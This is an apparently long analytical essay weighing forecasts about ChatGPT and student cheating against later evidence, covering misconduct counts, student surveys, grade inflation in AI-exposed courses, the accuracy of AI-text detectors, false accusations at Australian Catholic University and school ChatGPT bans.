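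The growth is real, but it starts from almost nothing. ChatGPT did not exist for the first months of the 2022–23 academic year, so cases were bound to increase. The counts are also small relative to the number of students. The Boar (2025), a student newspaper at the University of Warwick, reported that the universities with records had investigated an average of 74 students and punished 51, at institutions with more than 20,000 undergraduates, which is fewer than four investigations per thousand students. In a national poll published in February 2025, 8 per cent of British undergraduates, or 80 per thousand, said that they had put AI-generated text directly into assessed work. Some of them had permission, and the question was not limited to that year. Even so, a gap of more than twentyfold suggests that most misuse never reached a disciplinary panel.

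One reason is that markers seldom notice AI-written answers. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence* reports that researchers at the University of Reading slipped ChatGPT's answers into a batch of real exam scripts, and the markers almost never flagged them. Another is that suspected cases are hard to prove. Des Fitzgerald of University College Cork told Times Higher Education that AI misconduct was "generally not at all provable, even where somewhat detectable".

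Counts also depend on how each university handles its cases. Queen Mary penalised every student it suspected, which probably means that it logged a case only when the evidence was strong. Southampton, Birmingham, Exeter and Imperial did not separate AI cases from other misconduct, and Cardiff and Warwick left the records with departments. Queen's University Belfast reported no cases in either year. Lancaster, asked about universities with no records, said that this "does not mean there are no academic integrity breaches". Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), which reviewed the misconduct procedures of all 140 British universities, found that they increasingly rely on students' declarations, oral questioning and admissions. Where cases rest on admissions, the total depends partly on how many students confess.

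AI-related penalties at three universities rose sixfold in a year, so a forecast that universities would prove more AI cases was right about the direction, size and speed of the change, though it was an easy forecast to make. These figures don't show whether universities proved more cheating overall, because they leave out ordinary plagiarism. If students who would once have copied from a website now asked ChatGPT, AI cases would rise and plagiarism cases would fall.

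### How much work chatbots do

Surveys of use give a closer measure of how much work students hand over to AI. The share of American teenagers who told Pew they had used the technology for schoolwork rose from 13 per cent in autumn 2023 to 26 per cent in autumn 2024 and 54 per cent in autumn 2025. Part of the last increase comes from a change in the question. The earlier surveys asked about ChatGPT, while McClain and colleagues asked about AI chatbots in general, so a teenager who had used only Microsoft's Copilot would have counted as a user in 2025 but not in 2024.

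"Help with schoolwork" also covers many uses that few teachers would object to. In the 2025 survey, four in ten or more had used a chatbot to research a topic or solve maths problems, and 35 per cent had used one to edit something they wrote. Only 10 per cent said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 21 per cent said some and 23 per cent a little. If the forecast of a surge is about work that students no longer do themselves, the 10 per cent is a better measure of it than the 54 per cent who got at least a little help.

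The British series has more detail. The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, has polled undergraduates about AI three times, sponsored by Kortext, whose products include an AI study tool. Times Higher Education covered the 2025 poll of 1,041 students under the headline *Nine in 10 UK undergraduates now using AI in assessments*. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports the latest poll, of 1,054 full-time undergraduates in December 2025.

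| Share of UK undergraduates | 2024 survey | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used generative AI for assessed work | 53% | 88% | 94% |
| Have edited AI text and put it into assessed work | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Have put AI text directly into assessed work | 3% | 8% | 12% |
| Consider putting AI text in directly acceptable | 3% | 6% | 15% |

The top row made the news, but it is the least useful measure of cheating. By the 2026 survey, 61 per cent of students had asked AI to explain a concept, the most common use. Stephenson and Armstrong also point out that universities encourage or require some students to use AI in their assessments. The share of students who used AI text directly is a better measure. It quadrupled in two years, though the survey does not show whether a student pasted in a sentence or a whole essay. The question also counts any past use, so a student who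 tried it once in the first year is still included in the third.

Students' attitudes changed along with their behaviour. Goodman had warned that cheating might become "potentially acceptable", and the share of students who see nothing wrong with pasting in AI text rose from 3 to 15 per cent, though that is still a small minority. Fear of punishment also seems to have weakened. Being accused of cheating remained among the most common reasons students gave for avoiding AI, but significantly fewer gave it than a year earlier.

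A third set of figures comes from Turnitin, which sells software that estimates how much of a text AI wrote and so has a commercial interest in the answer. It announced in 2026 that 53.6 per cent of the Australian university and college work submitted through its system between October 2025 and April 2026 contained some AI writing, and that 10 per cent was more than 80 per cent AI-written. Amara Atif and Meena Jha, in an article republished by UTS, the University of Technology Sydney, cautioned against reading these as rates of misconduct. The software estimates whether AI was involved, and a student with a high score may have declared the use and had permission. Any errors the software makes also affect the figures. Still, the 10 per cent figure is close to the 12 per cent of British undergraduates who admit to pasting in AI text, although the first is a share of assignments and the second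 is a share of people.

None of these series starts before ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether AI added to the old ways of avoiding work or replaced them. A student who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph might otherwise have copied one from a website.

### Grades in courses that chatbots can do

Grades go back that far, and they don't depend on what students admit. If students were handing in chatbots' work, grades should have risen most in courses where a chatbot can do the tasks. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, tested this at a large, selective public university in Texas, which publishes the grades and syllabus for each course. He used 319 courses, across 84 departments, that ran every autumn from 2018 to 2025 with more than 20 students. These courses had 507,076 graded enrolments.

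Chirikov measured each course's exposure to AI as the share of tasks in its autumn 2022 syllabus that involved writing or coding. An OpenAI model listed the tasks, such as "write essay" or "present findings". The university published the syllabi in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, so instructors could not have adapted them to it.

He then compared how grades changed in more and less exposed courses, a method that economists call difference-in-differences. In simplified form, his model is:

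share of A grades = course's usual level + effect of the year + β × exposure (from 2023 on)

The first term accounts for some courses always giving more As than others. The second removes anything that shifted grades across the whole university in a given year, such as increasingly lenient grading. β is the extra rise after ChatGPT that is associated with exposure. The method works only if grades in the two kinds of course would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. They did so from 2018 to 2022, which makes the assumption more believable.

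Chirikov estimates β at 13 percentage points, or about 30 per cent more As than in 2022, when As averaged 44 per cent of grades. The additional As seem to have come mainly from students who would otherwise have received an A-minus or a B-plus, and grades below those hardly changed. The average grade rose by 0.12 on a four-point scale.

Because exposure runs from 0 to 1, the 13-point β is the gap between a course with no writing or coding tasks and one with nothing else, not the rise in a typical writing course. At least a fifth of the courses had no such tasks, but few came close to having only such tasks. In the average course 24 per cent of tasks were writing or coding, and the middle half of courses ranged from 6 to 36 per cent. The estimated gap between a course at 6 per cent and one at 36 is about four points. That fits the overall rise in the average share of As across all 319 courses,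 from 44 per cent in autumn 2022 to 48 per cent in autumn 2025.

Grades in exposed courses could have risen without cheating, either because students learned more with a chatbot's help or because stronger students moved into those courses. Chirikov looked at homework to separate these explanations from cheating. If students knew more or were more able, they should also do better in supervised exams, so grades should rise in exposed courses regardless of how they are assessed. If a chatbot was doing the work, grades should rise mainly in exposed courses where unsupervised work counts for a lot.

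The grades followed the second pattern. In courses where take-home work made up 30 per cent of the grade or less, exposure made almost no difference to the share of As (1.7 points, well within the margin of error). The effect was 16 points larger in courses where take-home work counted for more. Chirikov also repeated the main analysis with oral presentations, which a chatbot cannot give for a student, and found no effect on grades. If his method were only picking up rising marks in discussion-heavy or humanities courses, this check might well have shown a rise.

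The homework result is central to the argument, but it is less precise than the headline figure. Its standard error is 6.4 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 29 points. When the outcome was average grades rather than the share of As, the extra effect in homework-heavy courses was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Chirikov cites supporting evidence from Hausman and colleagues (2025), who compared the same students' grades in take-home and in-class courses at an Israeli university. They found that grades in the take-home courses rose and bunched together once AI was available.

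Other explanations have not been fully ruled out. Instructors who were unsure whether a student or a chatbot wrote a polished essay may have given it the benefit of the doubt, which would also raise homework grades but not exam grades. Students may also have become better at essays in ways that exams do not test. Chatbots doing some of the homework is a simpler explanation than either.

The study can't show how much of this broke any rules. Chirikov had grade totals for whole courses, with no record of who used AI or for what. The university left AI policy to its instructors, and by autumn 2025 about 63 per cent of the courses had an AI policy. A student could have raised an A-minus to an A by polishing an essay with AI, with the instructor's permission, or by secretly submitting an essay written by a chatbot. Chirikov told Times Higher Education, in *Grade inflation much higher in 'AI-exposed'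 degrees* (2026), that a rise in grades does not automatically mean something is wrong.

The study suggests that chatbots added to cheating rather than only replacing older kinds. If students had only replaced copied paragraphs and bought essays with chatbot text of similar quality, grades in homework-heavy courses would probably not have risen much. The rise in grades and the quadrupling of pasted AI text in Britain make it likely that, by the end of 2025, students were handing in considerably more work they had not done themselves. If that is what cheating means, the forecast of a surge was right about direction and probably about size. But the surge came later than forecast, a year or two later for anyone who expected it in spring 2023. In HEPI's first survey, more than a year after ChatGPT's release, only 3 per cent of undergraduates had put AI text directly into their work.

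### Lancaster and the essay mills

Lancaster was right when he told Nature that essay mills already offered students much of what ChatGPT did. Read as a forecast that little would change, his remark held up well for the share of students who cheat, at least through 2023, but badly for the amount of work they handed off. His comparison left out the price. Few students will pay hundreds of dollars and wait days for help with a weekly homework task, but they can use a free service that takes seconds for every assignment.

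He adjusted quickly, telling Times Higher Education in March 2023 that the ordinary, quickly written essays then on sale "just won't have a market" (*Essay mills 'under threat from rise of ChatGPT'*, 2023). By November 2024 he stressed "the ease of which GenAI access is now available to students". Coles's prediction that essay mills would soon go out of business is harder to check, because sellers in an illegal or disreputable trade have little reason to publish their accounts.

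Price was not the only thing holding students back, however. By December 2025 a British undergraduate could get an essay for free, with only a small chance of a disciplinary case, yet 88 per cent did not report ever putting AI text directly into assessed work. Some were probably not telling the truth, and a quarter of all students had used AI text after editing it. But if cost had been the main barrier, as Goodman's and Coles's arguments implied, far more students should have submitted AI text within three years.

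## Could software or teachers detect AI-written work?

British students who handed in a chatbot's text in 2025 ran only a small risk of a disciplinary case. In the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, several people expected a much higher risk because they thought markers or software would recognise such text.

Lancaster, who doubted that ChatGPT added much to essay mills, predicted in the same Nature article of December 2022 that markers would recognise AI-written essays by their invented quotations and irrelevant references. A poll of Nature's readers in January 2023 also suggested that such essays were easy to flag, but this is weak evidence because readers would not have known about the ones they missed.

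Turnitin believed its software could detect AI writing. Eric Wang, its vice president, told Mollenkamp that human writing is idiosyncratic, whereas a chatbot favours high-probability words, leaving a "statistical artifact" that a program can test for. In February 2023, Turnitin (2023) announced a detector that, in its laboratory, identified 97 per cent of text by ChatGPT and GPT-3 and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 in 100 human texts. Wang was confident that the technology would keep up as AI writing evolved. When the detector came out that spring, Annie Chechitelli, the chief product officer, said in EdWeek Market Brief's *Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool* that the company flagged text only when it was 98 per cent sure that AI had written it.

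Others thought reliable detection was impossible. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text*, which announced the company's own detector in January 2023, called it "impossible to reliably detect all AI-written text". In The Washington Post's *Detecting AI May Be Impossible. That’s a Big Problem For Teachers*, a column from about June 2023, Soheil Feizi, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, proposed that a detector used on students should wrongly flag no more than 0.01 per cent of honest work, or one essay in 10,000. He said that meeting this standard was impossible and would become harder as language models improved, because human and AI text were growing more alike.

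Turnitin's figures of 97 per cent and 1 per cent can serve as thresholds for judging the claim that detection works, and Feizi's 0.01 per cent as the threshold for judging the claim that it can't. Lancaster gave no figure, but can fairly be read as predicting that markers would notice most chatbot-written essays.

### How a detector sorts essays

A detector scores each text, for instance from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text that looks more like AI writing. It flags every text that scores at or above a set threshold.

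Some detectors base the score on predictability. After the words "the committee reached a", a language model rates "decision" as a likely next word and "lighthouse" as very unlikely. A text made up mostly of likely words gets a high score. So does a text that is equally predictable throughout, because people tend to mix plain sentences with surprising ones. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the detector GPTZero relies on these two measures. A rival called Pangram uses a neural network instead of measuring predictability. The network learned its own ways of telling human and AI writing apart by training on examples of both.

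A detector's score measures only how closely a text resembles AI writing. Some people write predictably and some AI text is unusual, so the scores for human and AI writing overlap, and no threshold separates them perfectly. With a higher threshold, a detector wrongly flags fewer honest writers but misses more AI text.

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) measured this trade-off for several detectors. One of them, Originality.ai, wrongly flagged 0.27 per cent of human passages and missed 30 per cent of those written by the AI model Claude Opus 4 when its threshold was set at 0.1. At 0.9, it wrongly flagged only 0.11 per cent of human passages but missed 42 per cent of Claude's.

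Chechitelli told Drozdowski, in *Testing Turnitin's New AI Detector*, that Turnitin estimated it found about 85 per cent of AI writing and accepted missing the rest to keep false positives below 1 per cent. This estimate was already well below the laboratory figure of 97 per cent.

### What a flag tells a teacher

The share of flagged students who are innocent depends partly on what share of the essays AI wrote. A false positive rate of 1 per cent therefore does not mean that 1 per cent of flagged students are innocent. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 85 per cent of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1 per cent of human ones.

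| | 20% AI-written | 10% AI-written | 2% AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written essays | 2,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| AI-written essays flagged | 1,700 | 850 | 170 |
| Human-written essays | 8,000 | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Human-written essays flagged | 80 | 90 | 98 |
| All essays flagged | 1,780 | 940 | 268 |
| Innocent share of flagged authors | 4.5% | 9.6% | 37% |

If b is the base rate, f the false positive rate and m the false negative rate, the calculation is:

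innocent share = (1 − b) × f ÷ [(1 − b) × f + b × (1 − m)]

The detector is equally good in all three columns, but a flag is weaker evidence in the last one. Almost everyone there is honest, so even a small error rate produces many false flags relative to real cases. The middle column is close to Turnitin's figure for Australia in 2025–26, when it rated 10 per cent of submissions as mostly AI-written.

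Turnitin's "98 per cent" figure made this harder to understand. A technologist at Johns Hopkins University told Drozdowski that it meant a 1 in 50 chance that a person had written a flagged text. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* says that if the tool rates 40 per cent of a text as AI-generated, it is "98% confident that is the case". Laboratory tests can't establish how likely a flag is to be right in a particular class, because that also depends on how many of the students use chatbots, which the tests don't measure.

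Errors also add up over a degree. If a detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest essays and its errors fall at random, a student who submits 30 honest essays has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false flag. But the errors probably aren't random. Aformeziem's *Catching the wrong students* describes a British student with autism whose writing a detector flagged twice, although the student had not used AI either time. Students with an unusual style may get several false flags while some others get none.

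### The detectors of 2023

OpenAI reported that its detector caught only 26 per cent of the AI writing in a set of difficult English texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the human writing, even though the company had set the threshold to keep false positives low. If 20 per cent of 10,000 essays were AI-written, a detector with those rates would flag 520 essays correctly and 720 wrongly, so most of the flagged essays would be human-written. OpenAI withdrew the tool on 20 July 2023 because of its low accuracy. It later held back another text detector, partly because of worries about people who write English as a second language, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Do AI Detectors Work?*.

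Turnitin's detector got mixed results in small tests. It correctly rated one text that Drozdowski had written himself and one by ChatGPT, and it recognised part of the AI text in a mixture of the two. Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler submitted 16 samples, and the detector got six right, three wrong and seven partly wrong. Among the errors, it falsely flagged an essay that a student had written entirely by herself. These tests are far too small to establish error rates, but they show that false flags could happen outside the laboratory.

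Seven weeks after the launch, after processing 38.5 million submissions, Turnitin (2023) acknowledged that its detector was producing different results in real-world use than in its laboratory. It ran 800,000 papers from before ChatGPT through the detector and found more false positives in documents rated as less than 20 per cent AI-written. It began to mark those scores with an asterisk and raised the minimum length for a check from 150 words to 300. The University of Melbourne's *Turnitin’s AI writing detection tool* reports that, in an August 2023 Turnitin white paper, the detector caught 84.2 per cent of AI-written documents and wrongly flagged 0.7 per cent of human ones. Different test documents may explain part of the drop from 97 per cent, but the newer detection rate was almost the same as Chechitelli's estimate at launch.

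One of Turnitin's figures was widely misunderstood. The company reported that humans had written about 4 in 100 of the sentences its software highlighted as AI-written, and called this a sentence-level false positive rate. The Washington Post reported that the software "incorrectly flags 4 percent of writing", which would be far more alarming because it would apply to all the sentences students write, not only the highlighted ones.

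The most influential finding of 2023 was that detectors were biased against non-native English speakers. Aformeziem summarises a study in the journal *Patterns* in which Stanford University researchers tested seven detectors. The detectors classified more than 61 per cent of essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but were almost perfect on essays by native speakers. People writing in a second language tend to use shorter sentences and a narrower vocabulary, which makes their text more predictable. The "statistical artifact" that Wang expected would reveal chatbot text therefore also put honest students under suspicion.

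Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, still cited this result in November 2026 as part of the evidence that detectors fail, and added that the sample was 91 essays. But the study tested software from early 2023, so it can't show how often 2026 detectors make the same mistake.

### Could markers do better?

Lancaster's prediction looked accurate at first. In early 2023, VICE's *ChatGPT is so bad at essays that professors can spot it instantly* collected accounts from professors who had caught students using the chatbot. Darren Hicks, a philosopher at Furman University, received an essay on David Hume that was clear and confident but made no sense. Other essays cited works that didn't exist. However, a marker had to know the subject well to notice such mistakes, and VICE acknowledged that better AI essays might be getting past professors.

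Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know which texts came from AI. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* (2025) summarises several. Fleckenstein and colleagues (2024) found that experienced teachers identified only 38 per cent of AI-generated texts. Novices did worse, and both groups were too confident in their judgements, which is a reason to distrust the Nature poll. Scarfe and colleagues (2024) ran the University of Reading experiment on five undergraduate take-home exams. Markers failed to flag 94 per cent of the AI answers and marked them, on average, half a grade boundary higher than real students' answers. Kofinas and colleagues (2025) told experienced markers to look for AI, but the markers still could not reliably identify AI-generated work. Some marked down genuine work because it seemed "too perfect".

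People can learn to spot AI text better. Jabarian and Imas cite a 2025 study by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, which found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing tasks identify it accurately. Experience with chatbots seems to help more than experience with marking, but few universities could have a frequent ChatGPT user read every essay.

Careless students continued to give themselves away. In 2024, academics told Times Higher Education about one essay with an advert for an AI essay company in its introduction and another that still contained a chatbot's statement that the text was AI-generated. In 2025, an academic at the University of Surrey wrote in the same publication that colleagues had pulled about 40 of roughly 900 pieces of work (about 4 per cent) for misconduct, mostly because they were obviously AI-generated. But in some areas, students had clearly used AI in most submissions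 that summer, though not necessarily against the rules.

The clues Lancaster named had also become less common. His forecast fitted the ChatGPT of December 2022, but by late 2025, chatbots that could find real sources and compile accurate bibliographies had existed for more than two years, according to the University of Sydney. He was right about the kind of mistake that would expose students, but wrong about how many students it would expose and how long chatbots would keep making it.

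### Detectors in 2025 and 2026

Detection software got better at identifying AI-written work, but teachers marking it did not. Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news articles, reviews, blog posts, novel extracts and résumés. They had each of four AI models write a matching set, and ran all the texts through three commercial detectors and a free one. In 2026, Epoch AI tested newer versions of the same three commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words by 99 writers. It also tested them on AI passages, some written from a simple request and others written to imitate a particular author's style.

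| Test and detector | Human text wrongly flagged | AI text missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own test, 2023 | 9% | 74% |
| Turnitin's own test, 2023 | 0.7% | 16% |
| Jabarian and Imas, 2025: Pangram | 0% | 1–3% |
| Jabarian and Imas, 2025: GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–3% |
| Jabarian and Imas, 2025: Originality.ai | 0.1% | 3–37% |
| Epoch AI, 2026: Pangram | 0% | 0% plain, 10% imitation |
| Epoch AI, 2026: GPTZero | 0% | 1% plain, 11% imitation |
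| Epoch AI, 2026: Originality.ai | 4% | 0.3% plain, 18% imitation |

The figures from Jabarian and Imas are for a threshold of 0.5, and the ranges show how miss rates varied between AI models. At that threshold, Pangram and GPTZero met the standard Turnitin announced in February 2023, catching at least 97 per cent of every model's text with a false positive rate below 1 per cent. The free detector labelled at least 90 per cent of the human passages as AI at almost every threshold. These differences between products help explain why critics and defenders of detection cite such different numbers. Aformeziem, for example, mentions an evaluation of 805 samples in which detectors averaged 39.5 per cent accuracy on unmodified AI text.

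Neither team tested Turnitin, so their good results can show that accurate detection is possible but not that universities had bought it. The passages were also not student essays, and neither team measured accuracy on non-native writers separately, so the bias that the Stanford researchers found in 2023 remains unresolved. The evidence closest to student writing comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before ChatGPT. It found "impressively low" false positive rates when counting only essays labelled as AI, but the rates rose when the researchers also counted those labelled "mixed", meaning partly AI-written.

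Feizi's standard, a false positive rate of 0.01 per cent, is harder to test. Jabarian and Imas adjusted each detector to keep its false positives below a chosen limit, and even at 0.01 per cent Pangram missed only about 1 per cent of the text by most of the AI models. But their sample of 1,992 passages was too small to confirm a rate that low. A detector that made no mistakes on a sample of that size could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 0.15 per cent, 15 times Feizi's limit. In October 2026, *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reported a larger test, in which Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts. That is 0.02 per cent, with a margin of error from 0.0005 to 0.11 per cent. The true rate could therefore be above or below Feizi's limit, but he was too pessimistic in calling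 anything close to it impossible.

Missed AI text is now the larger problem. In Epoch AI's test, the detectors caught nearly all AI text produced by a simple request but missed 10 to 18 per cent of text that imitated an author's style. They did worst on imitations of scientific writing, missing 24 to 29 per cent. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* points out that academic writing is probably where people use detectors most. Students can also disguise AI text. Jabarian and Imas found that one commercial detector handled disguised text well in 2025, but *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that most disguised text escaped detection.

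Detectors also face text that a person wrote and a chatbot then edited, for which the correct label is unclear. Pangram labelled as fully human between 27 per cent (in the social sciences) and 45 per cent (in the health sciences) of human abstracts that AI had rewritten. *Large Language Model Turnover* treats these as misses, but *Why AI Detection Fails* treats flags on lightly edited abstracts as the errors, because many institutions allow that kind of help. It found that Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of such abstracts and GPTZero 38 to 49 per cent. If a university allows chatbots to correct grammar but not to write paragraphs, an overall score can't show which of these a student used one for.

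### From a score to an accusation

An accurate detector can still lead to unfair accusations if a university treats its score as proof. Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, explains that such a score is weak evidence at a hearing because the detector doesn't show the reasons for it, which leaves the student little to respond to and the panel little to check. Plagiarism software can show the dated source of a copied paragraph, so the match is hard to dispute.

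Australian Catholic University (ACU) became the best-known example. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) cites internal documents that recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90 per cent of them related to AI. ACU took six months to clear one nursing student, whose transcript was marked "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs. A paramedic student submitted dozens of pages of evidence in response to a report that rated 84 per cent of his essay as AI-written.

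In *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, Australian Catholic University had told its staff that a Turnitin score should not be the only evidence for an allegation, and suggested also looking for fabricated references and quotes. The university told Bergin that it immediately dismissed any case that rested on the score alone, but the emails and documents she obtained indicated that it had regularly relied on the Turnitin report by itself.

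Some later press accounts misreported the numbers. *How Australian Universities' War on AI Cheating Became War on Trust* (2026) stated that ACU had wrongly accused 6,000 students and that 90 per cent of cases were "overturned or unsubstantiated". In Bergin's report, 90 per cent was the share of cases that involved AI, as NDTV's *Australian university caught using AI to wrongly accuse students of cheating* correctly stated. The only figure for dismissals came from ACU, which said that it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation. If there were 6,000 referrals, ACU dismissed about 1,500, some of which may have had nothing to do with AI. Neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach proves whether a student cheated.

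Even the original figures are hard to reconcile. ACU said that the total was "substantially overstated" and that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI. If 90 per cent of 6,000 referrals were about AI, only 600 were about anything else, so the university could have confirmed at most 600 breaches without AI and a similar number with it. Those breaches, about 1,200 at most, and the 1,500 dismissals account for less than half of the referrals. Either the leaked total was too high, as ACU claimed, or the university settled most cases in some other way, or it opened many cases as AI misconduct and confirmed them as something else.

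Australian Catholic University switched off its Turnitin AI detector on 17 March 2025. The university's *Turnitin AI indicator tool* (2025) described the change as a pilot, and Bergin reported that the university had known of problems with the detector for more than a year. False accusations also reached the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the ombudsman for students in England and Wales. In July 2025 it criticised universities that had relied too heavily on detectors, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*. But the ombudsman's *Casework note* says that the number of AI complaints "remains low", which may partly reflect how few students take a case that far.

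There is no good count of false accusations in the United States either. Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026) cites a memo in which Washington State University estimated almost 1,500 false flags among nearly 150,000 assignments in one term. The university got this figure by applying a 1 per cent error rate to all the assignments. Vanderbilt University had used the same method in 2023 to estimate 750 false flags among 75,000 papers. Hearing results at Washington State are a more direct sign of trouble. Between 2023 and 2025, its hearing boards found students "not responsible" in a third of AI cases because the detector's score was the only evidence.

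Many universities stopped using AI detectors even as the best ones improved. Curtin University in Perth disabled Turnitin's on 1 January 2026. Its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) said the change was about "fostering trust and clarity", and a guide for Curtin staff added that nobody could reliably detect or prohibit AI use in unsupervised work. The University of New England, also in Australia, switched off its detector that February because it no longer needed one, not because of the detector's accuracy. It had stopped restricting AI in students' learning tasks and moved the tasks that certify their knowledge into controlled settings.

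Others still use detectors, usually with conditions. At Melbourne, a high score "is not proof", and staff need other evidence before they can make an allegation. Flags can still distress students. UMSU, the university's student union, reported that one student faced a hearing over a flag before the university dropped the allegation. Aformeziem wrote that British universities had not switched their detectors off, as some abroad had. Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, contacted nine South African universities and found that some had stopped using detectors and one had never started. Turnitin itself reported in 2026 that institutions were moving away from detection alone (Lagonsin, 2026, *Turnitin sees shift from AI detection to classroom use*).

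### How the verdict changes with the date

| Prediction | Summer 2023 | End of 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software can detect AI text (Turnitin) | Fell short of its own 97% | Right for text wholly by AI | Right for plain AI text, weaker on imitations |
| Reliable detection is impossible (Feizi) | Looked right | Too strong for text wholly by AI | Too strong for plain AI text, still right for edited text |
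| AI essays expose themselves (Lancaster) | Right for poor essays | Wrong for most essays | Wrong for most essays |

When OpenAI withdrew its detector in July 2023, Feizi's prediction probably looked more accurate than Wang's. OpenAI could not recognise most AI text, and Turnitin was correcting its own claims. Two years later, the best commercial detectors had reached Turnitin's original figures. Wang was therefore right that detection would improve and, for text written wholly by AI, right about how accurate it would become. He was too optimistic about speed, since detectors first met his company's standard in independent tests in 2025, not in the year of the launch.

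Evidence from late 2026 shows that AI models can now imitate individual writers well enough to get a noticeable share of their text past every detector that Epoch AI tested, so Wang's promise to keep pace holds only in part. Feizi expected better language models to make plain AI text harder to detect, and they did not. But he also said that people would have to get used to not knowing whether AI had written part of a document or edited it, and that still applies to the work of the many students who combine their own writing with a chatbot's.

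## School bans and the comparison with the calculator

Some school districts blocked ChatGPT before they knew whether AI-written work could be detected. Los Angeles blocked it on its networks and devices in December 2022. On 3 January 2023 New York City, which runs the largest school system in the United States, confirmed that it had done the same. In Chalkbeat's *NYC education department blocks ChatGPT on school devices, networks*, Jenna Lyle, a spokeswoman for the city's education department, cited harm to learning and doubts about the safety and accuracy of the chatbot's answers, and said that the tool "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills".

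Lyle's statement did not mention cheating. But Los Angeles gave academic honesty as its reason, and Business Insider's *CEO of ChatGPT maker responds to schools' plagiarism concerns* (2023) described New York's block as a measure against plagiarism too. The purpose matters for judging the ban, because a block on school equipment can keep chatbots out of lessons but can't stop a student from using one on an essay at home.

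New York's ban was also only partial. Students could still open ChatGPT on their own phones, and schools could request access. Banks writes in *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard* that the city had put ChatGPT on the same list of restricted websites as YouTube, Netflix and Roblox.

### The first bans and New York's reversal

Even in January 2023, many large American districts had not blocked ChatGPT. Chalkbeat's *New York City schools blocked ChatGPT* reported that week that, of eight other districts, Los Angeles and Baltimore County had blocked the site, while Chicago, Philadelphia and four more had not. Seattle and Oakland soon banned it too, and Gizmodo reported a ban in Fairfax County, Virginia. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is going to change education, not destroy it* reported that Australian school authorities in Queensland and New South Wales had also begun blocking it. Two British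 universities, Imperial College London and Cambridge, instead warned students not to use it to cheat.

New York City reversed its school ban after four and a half months. David Banks, the city's schools chancellor, wrote on 18 May 2023 that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what generative AI could do for students and teachers, and that students would work in a world where they needed to understand it. He still called the initial caution justified. His staff had talked to technology companies and to the city's teachers, some of whom were already using the chatbot. At one middle school in Queens, pupils checked the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers and teachers tried it for lesson plans and grading. By September 2024, Banks was telling an audience of administrators and union leaders that AI could "revolutionize" how the school system worked, according to Chalkbeat's *AI’s new role in NYC schools*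 (2024).

Los Angeles also moved toward allowing AI tools. In August 2023 its school superintendent said he was considering a more permissive policy. Students aged 13 or over could later use approved AI tools if they had taken a digital citizenship course and read the district's rules, according to Merod (2026), in *LAUSD restricts all students from using AI tools*.

### The case against bans

Many opponents of the bans thought schools had been through this before. Adam Stevens, a history teacher in Brooklyn, told Chalkbeat that people had said the same about Google 15 or 20 years earlier. *Banning AI in Schools Is the Wrong Move*, an essay from the private school Avenues, compared New York's reasons with those that schools gave for banning calculators in the 1970s and, over the next two decades, first computers and then the internet. It described the earlier reasons as now seeming quaint.

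Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the calculator comparison famous in an interview that January. He said people had adapted to calculators and changed what they tested in maths classes, and that generated text was "a more extreme version of that", with more extreme benefits. He expected everyone to adapt, to be better off and not to want to go back. In the same interview, he predicted that "we'll probably adapt faster than we think" (Bello, 2023, *ChatGPT*). Altman had a product to sell, but he used the comparison again at Harvard in May 2024, after the early bans had ended, and added that what people mean by cheating changes over time (Harvard Gazette, 2024, *Did student or ChatGPT write that paper*).

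Kevin Roose's New York Times column *Don’t Ban ChatGPT in Schools. Teach With It* (2023) argued that ChatGPT's potential as an educational tool outweighed its risks. The Los Angeles Times opinion essay *Don’t ban chatbots in classrooms* (2023) disputed Lyle's reasoning and said that a chatbot can and should build critical thinking. Both pieces offer mostly judgements and advice, so they can't be scored as forecasts, but they help explain why so many people expected the bans to fail.

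*Is ChatGPT Good or Bad for Higher Ed?* (Drozdowski, 2023) quoted Marc Watkins, who taught writing at the University of Mississippi, as predicting that students would use AI "to augment the writing process, not replace it". The quotation omits some words after "students", so it may leave out a condition Watkins attached.

### How far the comparison holds

The calculator comparison works best as a rule about when to let students use a tool. In a dialogue that Education Week (2023) published, both contributors accepted that people learning a skill should not have technological help at first, so beginners in maths should not use calculators and children just learning to write should not use ChatGPT. A school that follows this rule bans the tool for some pupils and teaches others to use it. Schools adapted to calculators without giving every child one in every lesson.

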